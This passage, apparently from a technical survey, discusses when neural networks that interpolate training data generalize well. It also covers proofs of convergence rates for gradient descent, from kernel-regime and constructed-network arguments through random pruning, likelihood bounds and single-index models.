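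Changing the network can also make training easier. Blum and Rivest consider a version of their network whose output neuron computes "exactly one of the two". Training it is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. However, a single neuron that receives the original inputs and all their pairwise products can classify any data that this network can, and linear programming can train it in polynomial time. With 100 inputs, the single neuron has about 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 in the network, and its statistical error is higher.

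Good performance does not prove that training has reached the global maximiser either, since the lowest possible training loss is usually unknown. Repeated runs from random starts show how much the results vary, but even if every run ends at the same loss, a lower one may exist. This happens in the one-neuron example whenever all the runs start from positive weights.

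## Networks that fit the training data perfectly and still predict badly

A network with as many neurons as observations is easy to fit exactly, but it then has many global optima. Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets*, prove that if the first hidden layer has at least n units, infinitely many functions minimise the squared training error, and all of them interpolate the data. Under Gaussian noise of fixed variance they all have the same likelihood. (With a fitted variance, the likelihood has no maximum.)

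### Three perfect fits to the same data

Let the truth be f₀(x) = sin(2πx) on [0,1], observed at 1,000 equally spaced inputs with noise of variance 1. Rescaling Yarotsky's tooth function gives a spike of height h at an input x₁ that falls to zero at a distance δ on either side. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the spikes at different inputs do not overlap, and three networks fit the data exactly:

- The first follows f₀ and adds a spike of height Yᵢ − f₀(Xᵢ) at each input. (A ReLU network only approximates the sine, but a few hundred extra units make the difference negligible.)
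- The second is zero apart from a spike of height Yᵢ at each input.
- The third joins neighbouring observations by straight lines.

The population error is the average squared distance from f₀ at a new, uniformly distributed input. A spike of height h adds 2h²δ/3, so 1,000 spikes add about 0.0007. The second network misses nearly all of f₀, whose average square is 0.5. At a fraction t of the way between two observations, the third network's error has variance (1 − t)² + t², which averages 2/3 over t.

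| Network | Training loss | Population error | Total change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth plus spikes | 0 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Zero plus spikes | 0 | 0.50 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Straight lines | 0 | 0.67 | 2 × 10⁶ |

Building the first network requires knowing f₀. Lin and colleagues replace f₀ with a small network that already estimates it well, then deepen and widen that network until it interpolates. They prove that a network with about log n layers, at least n units in the first layer and about log n units in each later layer has infinitely many global optima that attain the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that infinitely many interpolants are almost zero away from the data, even when the labels contain no noise.

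### Why the earlier rate theorems do not apply

The fast-rate argument bounds the excess risk by a sum that includes the expected maximum, over the class, of R(f) + R(f₀) − 2S(f), where R is the population loss and S is the sample loss. An interpolating network has S(f) = 0 and R(f) ≥ v, where v = R(f₀) is the noise variance. The maximum, and therefore the bound, is at least 2v at every sample size.

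The rate theorems avoid this problem by limiting the number or size of the weights so tightly that no network in the class can interpolate noise. Every global optimum in such a class attains the rate.

### Gradient descent to a bad optimum

Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, prove that gradient descent can almost minimise the training loss and still miss the minimax rate. Their network is a weighted sum of many small sigmoidal networks with random inner weights. If distinct inputs are not too close together, gradient descent brings the training loss within 1/(n·log n) of the smallest value any function could reach, with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The theorem's setting is far from practical, with n³⁷ small networks and 2n⁹⁷ gradient descent steps for one input and two hidden layers.

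The second half of the argument applies to any method that nearly minimises the training loss over all functions. Suppose the input takes each of the values 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 with equal probability, and the label is a fair coin toss, +1 or −1. The true function is zero everywhere. If a value occurs j times in the sample, the minimiser outputs the average of its j labels, which has a mean square of 1/j. For large n, about 37% of the values occur once, 18% twice and 6% three times, so the expected squared error is at least

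0.37 + 0.18/2 + 0.06/3 + … ≈ 0.48.

The proven bound, which also allows for imperfect training, is 1/6 for all large n. A network restricted to constants would have an error of 1/n.

This example works because new inputs often coincide exactly with training inputs, so fitting the noise in narrow spikes still harms predictions. It also requires the number of possible inputs to grow with n. With a fixed set of 1,000 values and a million observations, the minimiser averages about 1,000 labels per value and has an error of about 0.001. Kohler and Krzyżak point out that Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov obtained optimal rates for an interpolating method in 2018 by assuming that the inputs have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. Lin and colleagues make a similar assumption. Interpolation loses the guarantee that least squares over suitably small classes has without any such condition on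 the inputs.

### Too few samples without any noise

Interpolation can also fail when the labels are exact. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, study networks that sum the squares of their hidden units, f(x) = ‖Wx‖². The labels come from a network of the same form with a full-rank weight matrix. The output depends on W only through the symmetric matrix WᵀW, which has d(d + 1)/2 free entries.

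If the true function is x₁² + x₂², the network (x₁ + x₂)² exactly fits the observations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have label 1. The network differs from the true function by 2x₁x₂, which has a mean square of 4 for standard Gaussian inputs. A third observation at (1, 1) would have label 2, but the network outputs 4.

Gamarnik and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With fewer than d(d + 1)/2 random samples, some network has zero training loss and a population error above a positive bound that depends on the true weights and the input distribution. With at least that many samples from a continuous distribution, every interpolating network of any width computes the same function as the true network. For d = 100 the threshold is 5,050 samples, even for a network with 100,000 weights. The number of weights alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network that fits the training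 data perfectly also predicts well.

Gamarnik and colleagues cite a result of Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee that the training loss has no bad local minima when n lies between d and a small multiple of d². Gradient descent therefore finds a global optimum in this range, but the range lies below the threshold, so that optimum may predict badly.

### What selects among the optima

Networks that fit the training data perfectly all have the same training loss, so the choice among them must depend on something else. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls a preference for some of these networks over others an inductive bias, and distinguishes it from regularisation, which gives up some fit to the training data.

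Weight decay explicitly favours networks with small weights. In the one-input example, if the penalty leaves out the units' constants, it is equivalent to a penalty on the total change of slope. Joining the data points with straight lines gives the smallest total of any interpolant, about 1/1,600 of the total for the truth plus spikes. Very weak weight decay therefore favours the straight-line network, which has the largest error in the table. With a stronger penalty, the minimiser no longer fits the data exactly, and Yang and Zhou proved that it attains the minimax rate when the penalty has a suitable strength.

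Gradient descent also tends towards some solutions over others with the same loss, a tendency called its implicit bias. Take a linear model with two weights and one observation, x = (1, 2) and y = 5. Every step moves the weights along x, so from (0, 0) they end at (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. From (2, −1), they end at (3, 1), which also fits exactly. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) describes how mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, minimises other measures of size. A measure close to the sum of absolute values would lead to roughly (0, 2.5). For networks, the implicit bias depends on the architecture and the loss. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, list results in which gradient methods favour small norms, low rank, wide margins between classes or flat regions of the loss.

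Early stopping prevents an exact fit. In linear regression, each gradient step multiplies the remaining error along a direction in the data by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. With η = 0.1, 50 steps fit 99.5% of the component along a direction with λ = 1 but only 0.5% along one with λ = 0.001. If the signal lies in the first direction and the second contributes mostly noise, stopping after 50 steps is close to ideal. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026) limits the total length of the steps in this way and obtains a nearly minimax rate for a network with far more parameters than observations.

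### When interpolation is harmless

Fitting the noise in the training data adds little error if it barely changes predictions at new inputs. In linear regression, for example, suppose the response depends on one coordinate of variance 1, and the model also contains p irrelevant coordinates of small variance λ. The minimum-norm interpolant uses the irrelevant coordinates to fit the noise, which adds an error of about n·v/(p − n). With n = 1,000 training points and noise variance v = 1, the added error is about 1 for p = 2,000 and 0.001 for p = 1,000,000.

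The irrelevant coordinates must also have little total variance, with pλ far below n. Otherwise the interpolant also uses them to fit the signal, and its predictions shrink towards zero. Peter Bartlett and others proved general conditions of this type for linear regression in 2020.

Lin and colleagues doubt that similar conditions can make all interpolating ReLU networks accurate, because inaccurate ones exist even for noiseless data. They prove that accurate ones exist but leave open how to find them. In practice, an interpolating network's error often neither falls to zero nor grows without bound. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, and the straight-line network is an example.

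### Optimiser or architecture?

Many researchers attribute the accuracy of large networks to the implicit bias of gradient descent. According to the volume hypothesis, the architecture is responsible instead, because among all weight settings that fit the data, those that predict well occupy far more volume than those that predict badly. Almost any fitting method would then work. "Guess and check" tests this by drawing random weights until some fit the training data. Chiang and others found experimentally that it generalises about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein attributed this finding to flaws in the set-up and found that guess and check generalised worse, especially for wide networks.

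*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that both outcomes occur in a simplified model. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries, and the network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices.

- Width hurts guess and check. As the network widens, the entries of a random product become independent Gaussians, so fitting the measured sums reveals nothing about the rest of the matrix. For a fixed training tolerance, the probability of a good result approaches that of ignoring the data. Gradient descent from a small random start still recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case.
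- Depth helps guess and check. A product of many random matrices is nearly rank one, so if the truth also has rank one, the chance of a bad result falls at least as fast as the inverse of the depth.

The depth theorem covers only linear networks with normalised weights. The width theorem leaves open the possibility that guess and check would work with a stricter tolerance at each width.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of a network with weights of ±1 reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Across three architectures, two image collections and training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images, the advantage of gradient training over a typical random interpolant generally shrank as the data grew. This may explain why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 training samples, disagreed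 with Yang and others (2026), who used larger samples and mostly found support for the volume hypothesis. However, 600 images and two-valued weights are both far from ordinary practice.

Madhow and Wang give a theoretical argument that a network's architecture can itself favor good predictions. They draw weights uniformly from all bounded settings that interpolate the data in a ReLU network of width W and depth D. If the data come without noise from a much smaller network of width w and depth l, the large network can reproduce the small one while leaving most of its other weights free, so the settings that predict well fill a large volume. With n observations, the probability that a prediction misses the truth by more than a small tolerance is then at most about w·l·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 10, l = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, this bound is 0.1 with three million observations,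 although the network has about nine million weights.

The bound grows with W, which is consistent with Alexander and colleagues' finding that random interpolants fail when width increases and the data stay fixed. Label noise weakens the bound much more. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, the bound includes a term of at least W times that share, so for W = 1,000 it is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

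## Convergence rates proved for gradient descent

Proving a convergence rate for gradient descent requires tracking the algorithm from its random start to the network it returns, then bounding that network's error on new data. Researchers have done this in two main ways. One is to show that a very wide network behaves during training like a kernel method, whose error rates are already known. The other is to show that training reaches a loss close to that of a network constructed for the proof, so the proof does not need the global maximiser. Nearly all these theorems concern squared error.

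### Wide networks as kernel methods

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and θ₀ for their random starting values. Close to the start,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The right side is linear in θ, and the gradient at the start serves as a fixed list of features. While this approximation holds, a step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error changes the prediction at a point x by

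−(η/n) Σᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ) · K(Xᵢ, x), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

This is the gradient descent update for kernel regression. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced K, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018 and showed that it approaches a fixed, non-random function as the width grows. Training is in the kernel regime when the approximation holds throughout.

A network with one hidden layer of H smooth units, f(x) = (1/√H) Σ a_r σ(w_r · x) with every a_r equal to 1 or −1, shows why width helps. Each weight vector w_r need only move by about 1/√H to change the output by about 1, because H effects of size (1/√H)·(1/√H) add up to 1. The curvature of σ then causes an error of about H·(1/√H)·(1/H) = 1/√H in the linear approximation. With 10,000 units, each weight vector moves by about 0.01, and the linear approximation is wrong by about 0.01.

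### Early stopping and the kernel rate

A kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the input space, and each has an eigenvalue λ_j. Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along pattern j by 1 − ηλ_j at each step, as in the linear regression example of the previous section. After T steps, with total training time τ = ηT, it has largely fitted the patterns with λ_j above 1/τ and barely touched the others. Two assumptions turn this into a rate:

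- The number of eigenvalues above a level λ is at most of order λ^(−γ), for some γ between 0 and 1. Training has then fitted about τ^γ patterns, and the noise in them adds an error of about τ^γ/n.
- If b_j is the coefficient of the truth on pattern j, the sum of b_j²/λ_j^(2s) is bounded. The part of the truth that training has not yet fitted then has a mean square of at most order τ^(−2s).

The two errors balance at τ = n^(1/(2s+γ)), and the squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s+γ)), which is the minimax rate under these assumptions. Papers usually write β for the exponent s, which measures smoothness relative to the kernel, but here β counts derivatives. If the kernel's function space consists of functions with k square-integrable derivatives, then λ_j falls as j^(−2k/d) and γ = d/(2k). A true function with β such derivatives has s = β/(2k), and the rate becomes the familiar n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

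For s = ½ and γ = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2). With a million observations, the rate is 0.001 and training should stop at τ = 1,000.

The network must be wide enough to stay close to the kernel method for that long. Atsushi Nitanda and Taiji Suzuki proved the first minimax rate of this kind in 2021, for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and a single pass of averaged stochastic gradient descent. Their theorem covers s between ½ and 1 and needs a width exponential in n. In 2024 Mike Nguyen and Nicole Mücke reduced the required width to a polynomial in n for full gradient descent. When s = ½ and γ = 1, it is about d⁵·√n, or a million units for d = 4 inputs and n = 1 million observations.

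### Deep networks in the kernel regime

Two June 2026 papers by Zhou, Wang and colleagues extend the rate n^(−2s/(2s+γ)) to deep, fully connected networks when 2s + γ > 1. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* covers ReLU units, and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* covers smooth units such as tanh. Both analyze gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, and assume inputs of length 1 and bounded responses.

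For smooth units, the proof connects the trained network to the kernel method in three steps. The bounds below omit logarithmic factors and a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

1. The trained network differs from its linear approximation by at most about τ³/H in squared error.
2. The linear approximation differs from gradient descent with the random kernel K of the finite network by at most about τ⁴/H.
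3. The random kernel is within about √(d/H) of its infinite-width limit at every pair of inputs. Changing a kernel by a small amount changes the predictions by at most about τ² times that amount, which gives a squared difference of τ⁴·d/H.

At τ = 1,000, τ⁴/H is 10¹²/H, which falls to 0.001 only when H reaches 10¹⁵. In general, the theorem requires a width above d·n^((2s+4)/(2s+γ)), times the factor for depth. Stochastic gradient descent needs a width of n^((2s+5)/(2s+γ)), or 10¹⁸ in the example, but it computes far fewer gradients. It takes about a million steps with one example each, while full gradient descent takes about a thousand steps with a million examples each.

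ReLU units need more width because their slope jumps when they switch on or off. Zhou and colleagues bound the distance between the random kernel and its limit by a multiple of H^(−1/6). For the same training time, this bound requires a width of about 10⁴⁵ in the third step alone, but the required width grows only polynomially with depth.

These widths are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary. In a simulation with five inputs, Zhou and colleagues found that smooth networks followed the kernel method more closely as the width rose from 64 to 512.

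Yang and Li (November 2026), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space*, study much smoother targets. They train both layers of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and insert a fixed matrix, which they call channel attention, between the layers. They compute this matrix before training from the random initial weights and an extra sample of unlabelled inputs. It raises every eigenvalue of the kernel to a power of at least 5, so small eigenvalues become tiny and training hardly fits the corresponding patterns.

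The true function must have correspondingly small coefficients on those patterns. For ten inputs from a distribution with light tails and the power 5, the squared error falls as n^(−65/75), up to a logarithm. This is also the minimax exponent for functions of ten variables with 32.5 derivatives, so the rate is fast because the class is very restrictive. The theorem does not require the inputs to have a density. At a million observations the rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants, but the width and the number of unlabelled inputs must both be of order 10¹⁵ or more. Yang and Li also show that kernel gradient descent attains the same rate on the same class of inputs on a sphere, so the network's rate is no better than the kernel's.

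### Features that barely change

The drawback of the kernel argument is that the network learns almost no new features. Zhou and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the weights and their starting values is at most 4τ, or 4,000 in the example. A hidden weight matrix of width 10¹⁵ starts with a squared length of about 10³⁰, so its relative change is below 10⁻¹³.

The initialization restricts learning even further. It makes the initial output zero by duplicating every unit in the last hidden layer and giving the two copies opposite output weights. The two copies' contributions to the gradient then cancel in all earlier layers. To first order, only the last hidden layer learns, and the earlier layers act as a random transformation of the input.

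The kernel does not depend on the labels, so kernel gradient descent is a linear estimator and has the limits described earlier for targets that vary along an unknown direction. The rate n^(−2s/(2s+γ)) is the best possible over the kernel's class of functions, but a much faster rate may be possible when the true function has hidden structure. Zhou and colleagues describe proving guarantees for training with substantial feature learning as an open problem.

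### Comparing with a constructed network

The decomposition in the opening section compares the trained network t with the global maximiser m of the likelihood, and m with a fixed network g close to the truth. Let S be the loss on the sample. The terms S(t) − S(m) and S(m) − S(g) add up to S(t) − S(g), so a proof can bound this difference directly, without m. The difference is never larger than the optimisation error S(t) − S(m), because m minimises S. Gradient descent only has to do about as well as g on the sample, so it doesn't have to find the global minimum, which is hard to compute.

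The network g depends on the unknown truth, so the algorithm cannot start from it. Jiao and colleagues explain how the proof gets around this for parallel networks, f(x) = Σ c_k φ_k(x), in which many small subnetworks φ_k receive the same input and an output layer adds them up with coefficients c_k. Their main example is a 2025 theorem by Kohler, Cho and Krzyżak for ReLU subnetworks. The output coefficients start at zero and the inner weights start at random values. The argument has five steps:

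1. **Construction.** A Taylor approximation on a grid with G cells per side gives a parallel network g with error of order G^(−β). The absolute values of its output coefficients add up to M, which is of order G^d. For β = 2 and d = 4, each subnetwork of g has width 56,250.
2. **Random search.** Among enough random subnetworks, some start close to each subnetwork of g. If a subnetwork has J weights between −B and B, a random draw lands within δ of every target weight with probability at least (δ/(2B))^J. With ten weights between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹³, so one success takes about 10¹³ draws.
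3. **Copies.** The proof finds R matches for each target subnetwork and gives each match 1/R of the target's coefficient. The function hardly changes, but the sum of the squared coefficients falls to at most M²/R. Call these coefficients c*.
4. **Convexity.** For fixed inner weights the network is linear in its output coefficients, so the loss is convex in them. A gradient step of size λ therefore satisfies

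   ‖c_new − c*‖² ≤ ‖c_old − c*‖² − 2λ·[S(c_old) − S(c*)] + λ²V²,

   where V bounds the length of the gradient. Adding this up over T steps of size 1/T shows that the best loss along the way exceeds S(c*) by at most ‖c*‖²/2 + V²/(2T).
5. **Projection.** The inner weights move as well, which could spoil the matches. After every step the algorithm pulls them back to within a fixed distance of their starting values. With R copies of each match, this movement changes the comparison network by at most a multiple of M/√R.

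Together these steps bound S(t) − S(g) by a multiple of

Mδ + M/√R + M²/R + V²/T,

which is as small as desired if there are enough subnetworks and enough steps. The algorithm returns the network with the lowest training loss it has seen.

The statistical part of the error does not depend on the number of subnetworks. The algorithm keeps the absolute output coefficients from adding up to more than a multiple of M, so the Rademacher complexity of the sum is at most about M times that of one subnetwork. The uniform gap between sample and population is then about M/√n, up to logarithms. Since M is of order G^d, the squared approximation error is M^(−2β/d). The two are equal at M = n^(d/(2(2β+d))), and the result is

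n^(−β/(2β+d)), times (log n)⁵.

This exponent is half the minimax exponent because the proof uses the uniform gap, which gives 1/√n where a localised argument would give 1/n. For β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, M is about 32 and the error is 0.032, compared with 0.001 at the minimax rate. Reaching 0.001 would take 10¹² observations. These figures omit the factor (log n)⁵, which is about 500,000 at n = 10⁶ and makes the bound uninformative there.

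The number of subnetworks must grow faster than n^(c(log n + 1)) for some constant c, which itself grows faster than any power of n. ReLU subnetworks need a depth of order log n to approximate products accurately, so J grows with n and a favorable draw becomes less likely. Even with c = 1, this is about 10⁸⁹ subnetworks for a million observations. The number of gradient steps is n² times the square of the number of subnetworks.

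### The minimax rate with random pruning

Units with a smooth S-shaped activation function can approximate products at a fixed depth, which keeps J constant and the network's size polynomial in n. For one hidden layer of such units, Braun and others proved in 2024 that gradient descent attains a rate of about n^(−1/2) under a condition on the Fourier transform like Barron's. For deep parallel networks, Kohler proved the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε) for every ε > 0. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026) extends this result to observations whose dependence decays exponentially with the time between them.

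In August 2026 Kohler and colleagues removed the ε and replaced the parallel architecture with a single network that they thin out at random before training. It has L hidden layers of H logistic units, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training works as follows:

1. Each unit above the first hidden layer keeps its connections to r randomly chosen units in the layer below. The other connections stay at zero.
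2. The output weights start at zero. The weights into the first layer start uniformly between −A and A, where A is a constant times (log n)·n^(1/(2β+d)), and the remaining weights start uniformly in a fixed interval.
3. Each gradient step first tries the step size 1/n. If the training loss does not fall by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient, the algorithm halves the step size and tries again, down to a fixed minimum.
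4. Training stops when the step sizes add up to 1. The algorithm then cuts off predictions outside ±c·log n.

If the inputs are bounded, the responses have Gaussian-like tails and the truth is β-smooth, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

(log n)^(4dL+3) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The conditions on the architecture are r ≥ 4(β + d)² and L ≥ log₂(β + d), rounded up.

The proof again compares the trained network with a constructed one, which here has the same random inner weights and differs only in its output weights. The constructed network splits each target coefficient among many matching subnetworks, so its output weights are tiny. After training, the loss exceeds the constructed network's by little more than 1/n times the average of Yᵢ². With responses of size 1 and a million observations, this is about 0.000001, far below the 0.001 that the minimax rate allows.

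More surprisingly, so large a network does not overfit. Because its weights are bounded, it has bounded derivatives of every order, and on cubes with sides of about 1/A it is close to a polynomial. About A^d such cubes cover the input space, so the logarithm of the covering number is of order A^d, which is n^(d/(2β+d)) up to logarithms. Dividing by n gives the minimax rate. For β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations, A^d is about 1,000, the same as the number of parameters in the best small network. The starting range of the first-layer weights thus controls the network's complexity, as the parameter count did in the classical theorems. It also has to match the unknown smoothness β.

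### How wide the pruned network must be

The theorem requires the width H to grow faster than

n^(8L·r^(L−1)·(d+1) + 10).

For β = d = 1, the smallest allowed values are r = 16 and L = 1. The exponent is then 8·1·1·2 + 10 = 26, so 100 observations require more than 10⁵² units. A second hidden layer raises the exponent to 522.

For β = 2 and d = 4, r is at least 4·6² = 144 and L is at least 3. The exponent is then

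8 · 3 · 144² · 5 + 10 = 2,488,330.

At a million observations, the width is a number with about 15 million digits. The authors' own simulations use a width of 2,000.

The cause is the proof's reliance on random search. The units that feed one unit in the top layer form a tree with up to r^(L−1) units at the bottom, each with d + 1 weights. The proof needs a random tree whose weights all lie within n^(−3) of their targets, and allows a factor of up to n⁴ draws for every weight. Spreading the output coefficients over enough copies then raises the exponent of n from 4 to 8 per weight. The argument never uses gradient descent to move a tree towards its target, so every useful feature has to arise by chance at initialization.

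The logarithmic factor is also large. For β = 2, d = 4 and L = 3, it is (log n)⁵¹. Even if the constant in front were 1, the bound would drop below 1 only at about 10²⁸⁸ observations.

The table compares the requirements at a million observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The kernel results use s = ½ and γ = 1, and the others use β = 2 and d = 4.

| Network | Proof | Squared error | Required size |
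|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, smooth units | Kernel (Nguyen and Mücke) | 0.001 | 10⁶ units |
| Deep, smooth units | Kernel (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.001 | More than 10¹⁵ units per layer |
| Deep, ReLU units | Kernel (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.001 | More than 10⁴⁵ units per layer |
| Parallel, ReLU units | Constructed network (Kohler, Cho and Krzyżak) | 0.032 | More than 10⁸⁹ subnetworks, if c = 1 |
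| Pruned, logistic units | Constructed network (Kohler and colleagues) | 0.001 | More than 10^14,929,980 units per layer |

All these sizes are sufficient, and no theorem here shows that smaller networks fail. But the proofs that compare with a constructed network give no guarantee at sizes anyone could build.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Kohler and colleagues also prove a version for inputs that lie close to a set of dimension d* < d, such as a curved surface that finitely many smooth or kinked patches can cover. With A chosen to match d*, the squared error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d*)), up to logarithms, because only about A^(d*) of the small cubes contain data, as with least squares.

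The inputs need not lie exactly on the surface, but their distance from it may be at most

n^(−1/(2β+d*)) · (log n)^(−4L−1).

For β = 2, d* = 4 and images with 784 pixels, L is at least 10, and the allowed distance from the surface at a million observations is below 10⁻⁴⁶, so in practice the images must lie exactly on it. The required width still depends on the full dimension d, and for these images its exponent of n is about 2 × 10⁶².

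For sums of functions of d* variables each, Kohler and Krzyżak obtained a rate for gradient descent that depends on d* rather than d, in the case β = ½. Linear methods can also handle such sums, as the earlier comparison with wavelets showed. Least squares over networks can exploit general compositions, but Kohler and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nobody knew whether gradient descent does so without exponentially large networks or training times. They also remark that learning the inner weights is unimportant in this line of work. The relevant inner weights stay close to their starting values, and gradient descent mainly fits the output weights. In that respect these networks resemble those in the kernel regime.

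### Likelihoods other than Gaussian

The theorems above are for squared error, which corresponds to Gaussian noise. The kernel argument depends on this choice because the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction f is then f − Y, which is linear in f, so the error along each eigenfunction shrinks independently of the others. Under cross-entropy the derivative is p − Y, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is nonlinear in f, and the errors along different eigenfunctions no longer shrink independently.

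Zhou and colleagues list several bounds on the misclassification rate of deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, all of which assume a margin between the classes. These bounds constrain the likelihood only weakly. A network that assigns probability 0.51 to a label whose true probability is 0.99 predicts the right label, but its KL divergence from the truth is 0.62.

The comparison with a constructed network is easier to adapt to maximum likelihood. The optimisation part of the proof needs only a loss that is convex in the network's output and changes at a bounded rate, and cross-entropy has both properties. However, the complete theorems in Jiao and colleagues' paper cover regression and an energy that arises in solving differential equations. A likelihood version would also have to deal with class probabilities near zero.

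Training on class labels with squared error gives a partial result. If Y is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the regression function is the probability p₀(x) of the first class. The theorem for pruned networks allows such responses and gives an estimate p̂ with mean squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Once p̂ is clipped to [0, 1], the squared Hellinger distance is at most twice the average of |p̂ − p₀|, because (√a − √b)² ≤ |a − b|. That average is at most the root mean squared error, so the squared Hellinger distance falls at least as fast as n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. For β = 2 and d = 4 this is n^(−1/4), compared with the nearly minimax n^(−1/3) that Yara and Terada proved for exact likelihood maximisers. The KL divergence can still be infinite, because p̂ may equal 0 or 1.

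*A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*, by Foss and Lamperski (2025), does give a guarantee for a likelihood. Their aim is to estimate the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q from samples of both. They use a ReLU network u(x) with one hidden layer of H units, draw the hidden weights at random, and train only the output weights. The objective to minimise is

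log E_Q[e^(u)] − E_P[u].

This is also the negative expected log-likelihood, under P, of the density e^(u)/E_Q[e^(u)] relative to Q. Its minimum is minus the KL divergence of Q from P, and its excess over that minimum is the KL divergence of the fitted density from P. Their error bound therefore also bounds the error of a density fitted by maximum likelihood.

Because the hidden weights are fixed, the objective is convex in the output weights. Its gradient has the unknown average E_Q[e^(u)] in a denominator, and the algorithm replaces this average with a running estimate. After each step, the algorithm caps every output weight at C/H in absolute value. If the inputs lie within distance R of the origin, u then stays between −2RC and 2RC, so the fitted density is bounded above and away from zero, and the KL divergence remains finite.

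With one fresh pair of samples per step, the average of the output weights over n steps has an expected KL divergence of order

H^(−1/2) + n^(−1/3),

with high probability over the random hidden weights. The logarithm of the density ratio must have a rapidly decaying Fourier transform, which implies about d + 1 bounded derivatives. The minimax exponent for the squared error of functions that smooth is above 2/3, so n^(−1/3) is at most half of what the smoothness should allow. The constant also grows exponentially with RC. At RC = 1, where u ranges from −2 to 2, it is about 43,000, and the bound falls below 1 only after about 8 × 10¹³ steps. If the hidden weights were trained as well, the objective would no longer be convex and the proof would not apply.

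## Problems where gradient training needs more data than the best estimator

The convergence theorems for gradient descent hardly require training to find any features. Theorists study the search for features in a model that has exactly one to find. In a single-index model, the response depends on the input through one direction,

Y = h(w₀·X) + noise,

where X consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, w₀ is an unknown vector of length 1, and the link function h takes a single number. In the simplest version, the learner knows h and fits one unit h(w·x), also with w of length 1. Under Gaussian noise of fixed variance, maximum likelihood again means least squares.

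A fairly small sample is enough to determine w₀, because the number of samples needed to choose among M candidate directions is proportional to log M. For d = 1,000, it takes more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to have one within 0.1 of every possible w₀, but log M is then only about 2,300. The overlap ρ = w·w₀ is 1 when the estimated direction w is exact and 0 when it is perpendicular to w₀. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* that an exhaustive search, though far too slow to run, reaches ρ² ≥ 1 − ε² with about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

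### Why a random start sees almost no signal

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so its squared overlap with w₀ is 1/d on average. For d = 1,000 the typical starting overlap is therefore 1/√d ≈ 0.032.

The Hermite polynomials show how much the loss changes at such a small overlap. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. Under Gaussian inputs, the average of He_j(w·X)·He_k(w₀·X) is 0 if j and k differ, and k!·ρ^k if they are equal. Writing the link function as h = Σ c_k He_k/k!, the expected squared error of the unit h(w·x), apart from the noise, is

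2 Σ (c_k²/k!)·(1 − ρ^k).

The information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 whose coefficient c_k is not zero. Near ρ = 0, the loss falls in proportion to ρ^k, and the gradient towards w₀ is proportional to ρ^(k−1). With k = 3 and ρ = 0.032, ρ^(k−1) is about 0.001.

The exponent is 1 for linear, ReLU and sigmoid links, 2 for z² and |z|, and k for He_k. Small changes to the link can alter it. For example, z³ has exponent 1 because the average of z·z³ is 3. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation, and z³ − 3z has exponent 3.

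### One pass through the data

One-pass stochastic gradient descent takes each step with a fresh sample, then rescales w to length 1. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many samples it needs. The gradient from one sample has d coordinates of order 1, nearly all of them noise, so its squared length is about d.

1. A step of size η adds about ηρ^(k−1) to the overlap on average.
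2. The noise makes w longer, and rescaling then shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d/2.
3. The best step size is η = ρ^(k−2)/d, which leaves a net gain of ρ^(2k−3)/(2d) per sample.
4. For k ≥ 3, adding up these gains from a start at ρ = 1/√d gives about d^(k−1)/(k − 2) samples before the overlap is close to 1.

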